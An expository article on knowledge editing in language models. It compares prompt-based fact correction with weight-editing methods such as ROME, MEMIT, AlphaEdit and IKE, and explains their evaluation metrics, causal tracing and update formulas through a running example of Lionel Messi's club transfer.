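# Correcting facts through the prompt as a baseline for editing facts in a language model's weights

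## What does it mean to repair a fact, and why compare with a prompt?

Knowledge editing changes one or more facts in a language model's output without retraining the model from scratch. It is needed because a model's training text stops at some date and because models learn some things wrongly. A weight edit permanently changes some of the numbers inside the model, while a prompt correction leaves them alone and puts the right fact into the text the model receives. Many weight edits rely on a diagnosis, a claim based on experiments inside the model about which components store or retrieve the fact. A prompt correction needs no diagnosis, so it is a useful baseline for edits that depend on one.

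### The model and the fact

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and in this way an answer grows. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer in a single line:

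$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents token $i$ after layer $l$. Each layer's attention block adds $a_i^{(l)}$ to it, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer's MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small network built from two matrices) adds $m_i^{(l)}$ and works on one token position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

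The weights are the entries of the matrices in these blocks. Training sets them, and they stay fixed when the model answers questions. The input is the text the model receives each time. The answer depends on both, so changing either one can change an unwanted answer. A weight edit applies to every later question from every user, while a prompt correction lasts only as long as its text is in the input.

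To make facts easy to count and compare, researchers write them as triples of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. The running example here is (Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami), which comes from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. A model whose training text ends before the summer of 2023 will probably complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with Paris Saint-Germain. The correction keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object:

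$$(\text{Lionel Messi},\ \text{plays for},\ \text{Paris Saint-Germain} \rightarrow \text{Inter Miami})$$

The usual symbol for the new object is $o^*$. Cohen and colleagues call this kind of change a modification, because the model already holds an object for that subject and relation. They contrast it with injection, where the fact is new to the model. Injection can also mean adding to a list, such as adding a newly found sibling to a person's existing siblings without replacing any of them. Triples leave a good deal out. In the Messi example, "plays for" has to mean his club, because he also plays for Argentina.

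### What should change and what should not

A repair that works for only one sentence is of little use. "Which club is Messi at?" and "Messi's current team is" should also lead to Inter Miami, and so should the same questions about "Leo Messi". His league should change from Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer, and his country of residence from France to the United States. Cohen and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects and define them as all the triples that a model would have to add, alter or drop to match the world after the edit. The club determines the league but only usually the country of residence, since a footballer can live across a border from his stadium. Whoever writes the test therefore has to decide how much inference to demand.

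The repair should not change other answers. Messi's date of birth doesn't depend on which club employs him, and the teammates he left in Paris still play there.

Some edits affect many more facts than others. Cohen and colleagues measure an edit's severity by the number of facts it affects. In their example, moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Messi's transfer is a milder edit because it affects fewer facts.

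### Four measures

Let $f$ be the model before the repair and $f^*$ the model after it. A weight edit produces $f^*$ by changing some of the network's weights, while a prompt correction $c$ keeps the old network and is placed before the question $q$, so that $f^*(q) = f(c, q)$. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines editing broadly enough to cover both, since its own method keeps the model frozen and stores the corrections outside it. The same measures can therefore be used to evaluate both.

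Reliability, which some papers call efficacy, is the share of corrected facts that the model now gives correctly. For a set $E$ of corrections, in the form that *MindBridge* (2025) gives it:

$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(s,r,o^*)\in E} \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(s,r)=o^*\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and $f^*(s,r)$ is the model's answer to a question made from the subject and the relation. For Messi alone, the score is 1 if the answer is Inter Miami and 0 otherwise. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses the same all-or-nothing count, with the president of Mexico as its example.

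Generalization is the same count over a set $P$ of paraphrased questions about the corrected facts, such as "Which club is Messi at?":

$$\text{Generalization} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,o^*)\in P} \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=o^*\right]$$

Locality, or specificity, concerns a set $U$ of unrelated questions and asks how many answers stayed as they were:

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{q\in U} \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(q)=f(q)\right]$$

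The comparison is with the model's answer before the repair, not with the truth. If the model gave the wrong date of birth for Messi then, it should give the same wrong date afterwards.

Many published locality scores do not follow this definition, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*. These scores compare the edited model with a fixed reference answer. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by giving an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from zsRE, a widely used question-answering set. A second model judged that only about 33% of the answers agreed with the reference. Even among those, only 0.5% strictly matched the reference wording, since a model can phrase a right answer in many ways. On the questions where the model disagreed with the reference, a laxer token-by-token score still came out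 at 37.6%. An unedited model has perfect locality by definition, so these scores were not measuring locality.

It also matters which unrelated questions the test contains, because a repair could pass on one kind and fail on another. Meng and colleagues observed that the random questions in zsRE detect damage poorly, since a bad edit is most likely to change the model's answers about closely related subjects. Their test set, CounterFact, therefore asks about other subjects that share the old object. In the running example these would be Messi's former teammates in Paris, and the model passes if it still gives Paris Saint-Germain a higher probability than Inter Miami. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the subject and changes the relation, which here would mean asking for Messi's date of birth.

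Multi-hop consistency is the share of questions answered correctly when the answer depends on the corrected fact through further facts. The facts form a chain in which the object of each is the subject of the next:

$$(\text{Messi},\ \text{plays for},\ \text{Inter Miami}),\quad (\text{Inter Miami},\ \text{league},\ \text{Major League Soccer})$$

"In which league does Messi play?" needs both links. Zhong and colleagues write three phrasings of each such question. If $D$ is the set of test cases, $Q$ the phrasings for one case and $a^*$ the right answer after the edit, then

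$$\text{Multi-hop consistency} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(Q,a^*)\in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in Q} f^*(q)=a^*\Big]$$

The large $\bigvee$ means "or", so one right answer in three is enough, which is lenient. They also drop chains with a link that the unedited model cannot recall. Otherwise, the model could name the wrong league even after a successful repair, because it had never linked Inter Miami to Major League Soccer. Some papers report a broader measure called portability. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also includes aliases and reversed relations in this measure.

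All four formulas check whether two answers are equal, so they need a rule for judging equality. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of rule can matter more than anything else in the experiment. The common practice is teacher forcing, in which the scorer feeds the model the correct answer so far at each step. A model that would have begun with "Paris" is given "Inter" and only has to add "Miami". The scorer then cuts the output at the length of the correct answer, so a model that would have continued to "Inter Miami Paris Saint-Germain" passes. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions that the models had got wrong. Average reliability was 95.6% under the common practice, but 38.9% when the models wrote freely and another model judged the result.

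Which repair scores higher can depend on how the test is scored. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared MEMIT, a weight edit, with a plain prompt correction on CounterFact, applying 16 corrections at a time to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. MEMIT scored higher, 0.866 to 0.794, when the test only measured which of two given answers the model rated more likely, but the prompt scored higher, 0.511 to 0.462, when the model had to write the answer itself. The written answer is the more relevant test for a model that people put questions to.

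### What a repair without a diagnosis is for

A baseline is a simple method that researchers run alongside a more elaborate one to measure how much the elaborate one improves the results. Suppose that a weight edit, placed where a diagnosis points, corrects 95 of 100 facts, including Messi's club, and that a sentence in the prompt also corrects 95. The prompt gets the right answers without any information about where the facts sit in the network, so the edit's score alone does little to support the edit or the diagnosis. Researchers can still credit the diagnosis with any advantage the edit has over the prompt on the other measures, and with the fact that the edited model needs no extra text.

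In 2023, Cohen and colleagues included a simple prompt correction in their tests, and it got the best scores. In 2026, Ren and colleagues reported that a simple retrieval baseline, which fetches the correction from a store and puts it in the prompt, did better than every weight-changing method they tried.

These results bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which repair works better, judged by the four measures and the resources each repair needs. The second is whether a repair's success supports the diagnosis behind it. Meng and colleagues thought it did. They chose where to apply their weight edit, ROME, by causal tracing, which finds the internal states that restore a right answer after the experimenter has garbled the subject. ROME worked, and it worked best at roughly the layers and token that tracing had identified on average. They concluded that middle-layer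 MLP blocks store facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) looked at the same relationship one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Edits did not work best where a fact's own trace was strongest, although they should have if tracing finds where the fact is stored. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8%. So ROME can be a working repair even though tracing is almost no help in predicting where a given edit will succeed.

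An experiment on truthfulness in general, rather than on single facts, shows most clearly how misleading a successful edit can be without a comparison. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention blocks. A standard diagnostic method identified 16 of these heads as the location of truthfulness. Optimized edits to those 16 made the model's answers about as truthful as an edit across all the heads did. This would normally count as strong confirmation that the method had found the right heads, but the same optimized edit often worked just as well on 16 heads chosen at random.

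A prompt correction is a looser control than the random heads. Wang and Veitch kept the type of repair fixed and varied only its place, so their result bears directly on the claim about place. A prompt changes the type of repair. Even if the model stores Messi's old club exactly where the diagnosis indicates, a sentence in the input could still override it. If the prompt works better than the edit, that is good evidence about which repair to use, but much weaker evidence about where the fact is stored.

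### Invented errors and real ones

Messi really did move to Miami, but most tests of knowledge editing use false facts, as if the correction said he had moved to a club he never joined. These counterfactual edits are used for a good reason. If the target is false and starts out improbable, the model's prior knowledge cannot explain a success. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, because earlier tests often asked for changes to which the model already gave a high probability. Huang and colleagues later found that, before any edit, Llama2-7B answered 47.4%, 37.5% and 61.4% of the questions correctly in three widely used test sets, so an edit that changed nothing would get the same scores.

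Invented changes are also easier to obtain. Zhong and colleagues looked for real changes by comparing copies of the Wikidata knowledge base from April 2021 and April 2023, but most of the differences came from how the database organizes its entries. They had to use only six relations, mostly offices whose holders change, and got 1,868 test cases, compared with 9,218 in their counterfactual set.

The drawback is that counterfactual edits can be strange. In one of those cases, the creator of WALL-E becomes James Watt, the University of Glasgow moves its headquarters to Beijing, and the model has to work out that WALL-E's creator has an employer based in Beijing. Real mistakes tend to concern obscure people or recent events, where the model has little or nothing to unlearn. A counterfactual edit has to override a fact the model already gets right, and when the edit is made in a prompt, the model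 has to go along with a sentence that contradicts its training. The best method for counterfactual edits may therefore not be the best for fixing real mistakes.

Huang and colleagues instead kept only questions that a model gets wrong, so reliability before any repair was zero. From 143,557 Wikidata triples they obtained 12,619 wrong answers by Llama2-7B, and somewhat more for each of two other models. One form of fine-tuning had scored close to 100% on the older test sets, but on these questions it scored only about 60% for two of the three models.

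Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that real errors being harder to repair explains only part of that drop. Under lenient scoring, their six methods averaged 95.6% on the models' real mistakes, the same as on zsRE and within a point of CounterFact. Under strict scoring, they averaged 55.7% on CounterFact, 43.8% on zsRE and 38.9% on the real mistakes. Switching to strict scoring lowered the averages far more than switching from invented facts to real mistakes did.

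## How does a weight edit get from a diagnosis to a changed fact?

Locate-then-edit methods use a diagnosis to choose one or more layers and a token position in the network, then an optimization to compute what to write there. Most of this section follows ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) from the first measurement to the changed matrix, because ROME came first and its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit keep its basic design.

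### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much a single hidden state contributes to a correct answer. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "Lionel Messi plays for".

In the clean run, the model receives the unaltered prompt, and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name before they enter the first layer. The model still receives "plays for", but it has lost most of the information about whose club to name, so the probability of Paris Saint-Germain drops. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter puts back the hidden state saved from the clean run at one token and one layer. The remaining layers compute as usual.

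If $o$ is the true object, $s_{\text{noise}}$ the noised subject and $h_i^{(l)}$ the saved state of token $i$ after layer $l$, the effect of that state is

$$\text{effect}(i,l) = P\big(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, h_i^{(l)}\big) - P\big(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r\big)$$

The first term is the probability of the true object in the restoration run, and the second is its probability in the corrupted run. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the Space Needle's city, and adding noise to the name "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. A restored state that raised the probability to 0.5 would have an effect of 0.499. Repeating the restoration run for every token and layer produces a grid of effects, which is the trace of that fact.

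Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the true object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the original states recovered much of this loss in two places. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, well before the end of the prompt. Restoring the state at layer 15 there raised the probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

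Attention and MLP blocks both contribute to a hidden state, so this result doesn't identify which of them supplied the information. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Because the method needs ten-layer windows, it can identify a range of layers but not a single layer.

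Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP blocks recall the fact or only pass on information that is already there. They restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, because they had helped only through what later MLP blocks computed from them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, presumably because they already contained the information. Freezing the attention blocks produced no such change. From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLP blocks receive a representation of the subject and add properties of that subject to the hidden state, and that attention blocks in higher layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt.

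### From an average trace to a default layer

ROME edits one layer. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 (counting from zero), which is near the center of the MLP effect and close to the depth where the freezing test shows the change. For GPT-J, their code defaults to layer 5. Hase and colleagues, who count from one, call it layer 6 and say the choice follows from averaged tracing results.

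ROME edits the same layer for every fact, even though traces vary from fact to fact. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last token, "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the word "Electric" hardly matters. ROME still writes at the last token of the name in these cases because the average effect is strongest there.

Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. If so, the choice among them should matter little, and many later users treat it that way. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at the layer preset in EasyEdit, a software library of editing methods, without running causal tracing. Tracing each fact separately would probably have helped little, since Hase and colleagues found that a fact's tracing results barely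 predict how well an edit to it works.

### The MLP matrix as a memory

An MLP block has two matrices. The first expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and a simple function then sets most of the negative ones to zero or close to it. The result is a vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the vector $m = Wk$, which the block adds to the hidden state. ROME changes only $W$.

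Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory of a kind that Kohonen and Anderson both described in 1972. The vector $k$ is a key, and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. Suppose the memory holds many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$. There are usually too many pairs for $W$ to reproduce all of them exactly, so the best it can do is to make the total squared error of $WK - V$ as small as possible. The matrix that achieves this satisfies

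$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

Training does not solve this equation directly. The rest of the derivation depends on the assumption that the trained matrix behaves as if training had.

Now let $k_*$ be the key for Messi and $v_*$ a value that would lead the model to Inter Miami. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that stores the new pair exactly and keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

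$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is with Lagrange multipliers, here a vector $\Lambda$, which turn the constraint into an extra term in the equation. Writing $C = KK^T$, the solution satisfies

$$\hat W C = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix, $WC = VK^T$, removes $V$, which nobody knows:

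$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the update rule:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Applying $\hat W$ to $k_*$ must give $v_*$, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value required for the edit and the value the layer produces now. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Once $k_*$, $v_*$ and $C$ are known, computing the change takes a single step.

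### Finding the key, the value and the covariance

To get $k_*$, ROME runs text that ends in the subject's name through the model and records the key at the last token of the name. The text before the name affects the key slightly, so ROME averages the key over 20 short random prefixes. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's combined score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1.

A token's hidden state can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. The key at the end of the name is therefore the same in "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Messi was born on", because the words that distinguish the two prompts come later. This means ROME has to store the new club under a key for Messi rather than one for Messi's employer, and the value has to produce Inter Miami for the first prompt without disturbing the answer to the second.

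The method finds that value by gradient descent, the same procedure of small improving steps that trains the model, but applied to one vector while the weights stay fixed. Let $P_z$ be the model's probabilities when the chosen layer's MLP output at the last subject token is replaced by a trial vector $z$. ROME sets $v_*$ to the $z$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

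In the first part, $p$ is the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", $x_j$ is one of the random prefixes, and the term shrinks as Inter Miami becomes more probable. The second part measures how much the vector changes the model's continuations of a different prompt $p'$, "Lionel Messi is a", so it penalizes a vector that makes Messi something other than a footballer. The weight $\beta$ sets how much this penalty counts. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and a whole edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

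The penalty isn't always enough to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift. After they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one of the edited model's continuations treated the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The last quantity is $C$, the uncentered covariance of the old keys, which describes the directions those keys tend to point in. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. They compute it once for the layer and reuse it for every edit.

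### A two-dimensional edit

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the formula does. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged and the old keys are spread equally in all directions. The key to edit is $k_* = (1,1)$, and its new value should be $v_* = (3,1)$.

The layer currently gives $Wk_* = (1,1)$, so the gap is $(3,1) - (1,1) = (2,0)$. The denominator is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 2$, which makes $\Lambda = (1,0)$. The new matrix is

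$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(3,1)$, as intended. The key $(1,-1)$, at a right angle to $k_*$, still gives $(1,-1)$. But the edit also unintentionally changes the output for the key $(1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(2,0)$. This happens because $(1,0)$ points partly in the same direction as $(1,1)$, and the matrix acts the same way on the component they share.

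The general rule follows from the update formula. For any other key $k$, the output moves by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 for $k_*$, 0 for $(1,-1)$ and one half for $(1,0)$, so $(1,0)$ receives half of the gap. This overlap is one source of locality failures. If the key for one of Messi's former teammates overlaps with Messi's, the edit also moves the teammate's value partway toward Inter Miami. Whether the model's answer about the teammate changes depends on how large the shift is and how strongly the model predicted the old answer. CounterFact's prompts about neighboring subjects test for this kind of damage.

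The covariance reduces the damage by moving it to where fewer keys lie. Suppose the old keys are larger along the first axis, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. The same calculation then gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the edited key is still exactly $(3,1)$. The output for $(1,0)$, a direction the old keys use heavily, now moves by only 0.4 instead of 1, but the output for $(0,1)$ moves by 1.6 instead of 1. For a single edit to a real model, the net damage to neighboring subjects can be small. GPT-2 XL preferred the right object for 78.1% of CounterFact's neighboring prompts before editing and for 75.4% after a ROME edit.

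Some locality failures have a source other than overlap between subjects. A question about Messi's birthday uses the edited key itself, so neither a right angle between keys nor the covariance can protect the answer. The method then relies on the value search to preserve it, and the only other prompt included in that search is "Lionel Messi is a".

### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME's constraint admits one new pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write thousands of facts in one operation. They put all the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and all the new values in $M_1$, and then look for the matrix that makes the combined squared error on old and new pairs as small as possible. The change to $W$ is

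$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of $R$ is the gap between the wanted and current values for one fact. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the old pairs count relative to the new ones.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT treats a misfit as an error to be weighed against others. MEMIT's looser requirement makes a formula for whole batches possible. In the two-dimensional case, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, this formula moves the output for $(1,1)$ to about $(2.33, 1)$, two thirds of the way to the target. The unwanted shift of $(1,0)$ shrinks in the same proportion, from 1 to about 0.67. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink both changes further.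 In GPT-J, raising $\lambda$ likewise improved locality and fluency but lowered reliability and generalization. The combined score was highest with $\lambda$ near 10,000, and the standard setting is 15,000.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. To choose them, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 501 facts in GPT-J and took the layers where freezing the MLP blocks made the largest difference, layers 3 to 8. Gradient descent first finds a vector $z$ to replace the hidden state $h$ at layer 8, again at the last subject token, such that the model gives the new object. The method then works upward from layer 3. With $L = 8$ as the top layer, layer $l$ has to supply

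$$\frac{z - h}{L - l + 1}$$

The change to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap. Because a change in one layer affects every layer above it, the method then recomputes the hidden states before changing layer 4, which closes a fifth of what remains. This continues up to layer 8, which closes whatever is left. Six small changes can replace one large one because each block adds its output to the hidden state. Smaller changes to each matrix should also disturb less of what the matrix already stores.

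Tests of different edit locations partly support the diagnosis. Editing more layers within the traced range improved reliability, generalization and locality. Editing late MLP blocks, where tracing had found little effect, gave considerably worse results, as did editing attention blocks. But the comparison covered only five sets of MLP layers, so it shows that the traced region is a good place to edit without establishing that its boundaries are right.

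With this design, MEMIT made 10,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-J, and the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of them. When there were few edits, ROME generalized to paraphrases better than MEMIT did, probably because of its exact constraint.

### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

MEMIT weighs old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the conflict by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of old keys. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$, a matrix that strips from any update the part that acts on those keys. The result satisfies

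$$\Delta P K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

Updates of this kind lie in the null space of $K_0$, so the layer's output for every preserved key doesn't change, whatever the new facts are. $P$ doesn't depend on those facts, so it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

The two methods' formulas differ little. When earlier edits with keys $K_p$ also need protection, they are

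$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

The old keys disappear from the bracket because $P$ already accounts for them. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the update, which keeps the solution stable. The $K_p$ term is meant to limit the damage that builds up over repeated edits.

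In the two-dimensional case, suppose that $(1,0)$ is the only key to preserve. $P$ then removes everything that acts on the first coordinate of a key, and the formula gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1,0)$, whose value ROME had changed, now keeps its value exactly. The edited key's value reaches $(2,1)$, only halfway to its target, because of the size penalty. The value of $(1,-1)$, which ROME had left alone, changes to $(0,-1)$. Only the preserved keys and their linear combinations are protected, so the value of any other key can still change.

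A second limit is that if the preserved keys pointed in every direction, $P$ would be zero and no edit would be possible. In real models the keys have at least a slight component in almost every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the edit possible, but it makes the guarantee approximate instead of exact. Their results are consistent with this. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made 100 at a time, the edited model preferred the right object on 67.9% of CounterFact's neighboring prompts. The projection helped a good deal compared with MEMIT, which scored 51.6%, but the result was still below the unedited model's 89.5%.

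AlphaEdit describes causal tracing as the first step of locate-then-edit methods, but for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J it reuses MEMIT's layers. It adds to MEMIT a way to protect old keys, which would work the same at any layer.

### What the diagnosis decides

| Choice | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of block | MLP, second matrix | same | same | diagnosis for the block, memory model for the matrix |
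| Token | last of the subject's name | same | same | diagnosis, averaged over facts |
| Layers in GPT-2 XL | 18 | 13 to 17 | 13 to 17 | diagnosis, averaged over facts; inherited by AlphaEdit |
| Layers in GPT-J | 5 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 | diagnosis, averaged over facts; inherited by AlphaEdit |
| New value | gradient descent | gradient descent | gradient descent | optimization |
| Change to the matrix | exact fit of one pair | least squares over many pairs | least squares after projection | optimization |
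| Protection of old keys | covariance $C$ | covariance times $\lambda$ | projection $P$ | statistics of sample text |
| Settings | weight of the drift penalty, steps, learning rate | $\lambda$, limit on the size of the shift, steps, learning rate | eigenvalue cut-off, steps, learning rate | tuning |

The diagnosis determines where the edit goes, and an optimizer then finds a value to write there that makes the model produce the new object. No step finds the old club and deletes it. The formulas use the layer's current output $Wk_*$ only to work out how far it is from the new value. If other layers also push the answer toward Paris Saint-Germain, the optimizer can find a value strong enough to outweigh them. The method therefore comes close to selecting for high reliability on the edited prompt, wherever the old fact is stored. Paraphrases and neighboring subjects are a stricter test of the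 chosen location, because the optimizer does not train on them.

Even the layer to edit can be chosen by trial and error. Meng and colleagues compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning, and they chose the layer to fine-tune by trying the candidates and comparing scores. The best was layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, both far from the layers they chose for ROME. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best at layer 18, its default, so a search over layers would have found the same layer without tracing.

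## How does a correction in the prompt work?

The simplest prompt correction is one sentence. More elaborate forms add an instruction, worked examples, a store of corrections, or a loop that splits the question into parts. Models readily copy from their input, so most of these additions are meant to limit the copying to relevant questions.

### The bare fact

The shortest correction is the new fact followed by the question, or by a sentence for the model to finish:

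```
Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. Lionel Messi plays for
```

In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this form on 2,000 records from CounterFact. They counted a case as a success if the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original one. GPT-J's success rate was 16.2% without a correction and 99.7% with the bare fact placed before the question. With the bare fact and a paraphrased question, it was 91.0%.

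The harm was to answers about neighboring subjects. GPT-J preferred the right object for 83.2% of these questions without the correction and for only 37.9% with it. In the running example, a sentence about Messi would often lead the model to place his former teammate Marquinhos in Miami as well. OPT-175B, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022, did no better, falling from 86.9% to 32.3% on the same test.

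### An instruction

The prompt correction that Cohen and colleagues used in 2023 opens with the words "Imagine that". For Messi, their template gives roughly this:

```
Imagine that Inter Miami would have been the club of Lionel Messi.
The club of Lionel Messi is
```

Cohen and colleagues began the correction with "Imagine that" because a counterfactual edit can contradict what the model learned in training. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) defines the correction as the same prefix followed by the new triple written as a sentence.

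Small models of that period rarely acted on the instruction. Cohen and colleagues tested the consequences of an edit only if the model knew the relevant facts before the edit and gave the new object when asked for it directly afterward. At most 20% of the prompt corrections met these conditions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the researchers left both models out of their prompt results. When the correction went into GPT-J's weights instead, an average of 717 out of 1,000 random edits met the same conditions, so missing background knowledge cannot explain the low figure for prompts.

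This seems to clash with the 99.7% for the bare fact on the same model. But the two studies used different prompts, facts and scoring, and scoring also mattered in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given answers, while Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens and looked for the new object in the text.

### Demonstrations

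Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. Zheng and colleagues used it in a method they named IKE (in-context knowledge editing), which shows the model when a new fact should change an answer and when it should not. Each demonstration consists of a new fact $f$, a prompt $x$ and the right answer $y$, in a fixed template:

$$\text{New Fact: } f.\quad \text{Prompt: } x\ y$$

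In a copy demonstration, the prompt repeats the wording of the new fact and the answer is the new object. An update demonstration rephrases the prompt and keeps the new object as the answer. A retain demonstration asks about something outside the scope of the new fact, so its answer is the original one. With an invented transfer of Pelé from Santos to Everton as the example, the end of an IKE prompt for Messi could look like this:

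```
New Fact: Pelé plays for Everton. Prompt: Pelé plays for Everton
New Fact: Pelé plays for Everton. Prompt: The club that employs Pelé is Everton
New Fact: Pelé plays for Everton. Prompt: Zito plays for Santos
New Fact: Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. Prompt: Messi's current team is
```

The first line is a copy demonstration, the next is an update demonstration, and the line about Zito, who played with Pelé at Santos, is a retain demonstration. A full prompt has 32 demonstrations (4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain), which come from different CounterFact records instead of reusing one fact.

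IKE chooses those records by their similarity to the new fact. A separate small model, a sentence encoder, turns each record's prompt, old answer and new answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings tend to get embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. IKE takes the 32 nearest records and puts the most similar last, next to the question. The test records are not among the candidates.

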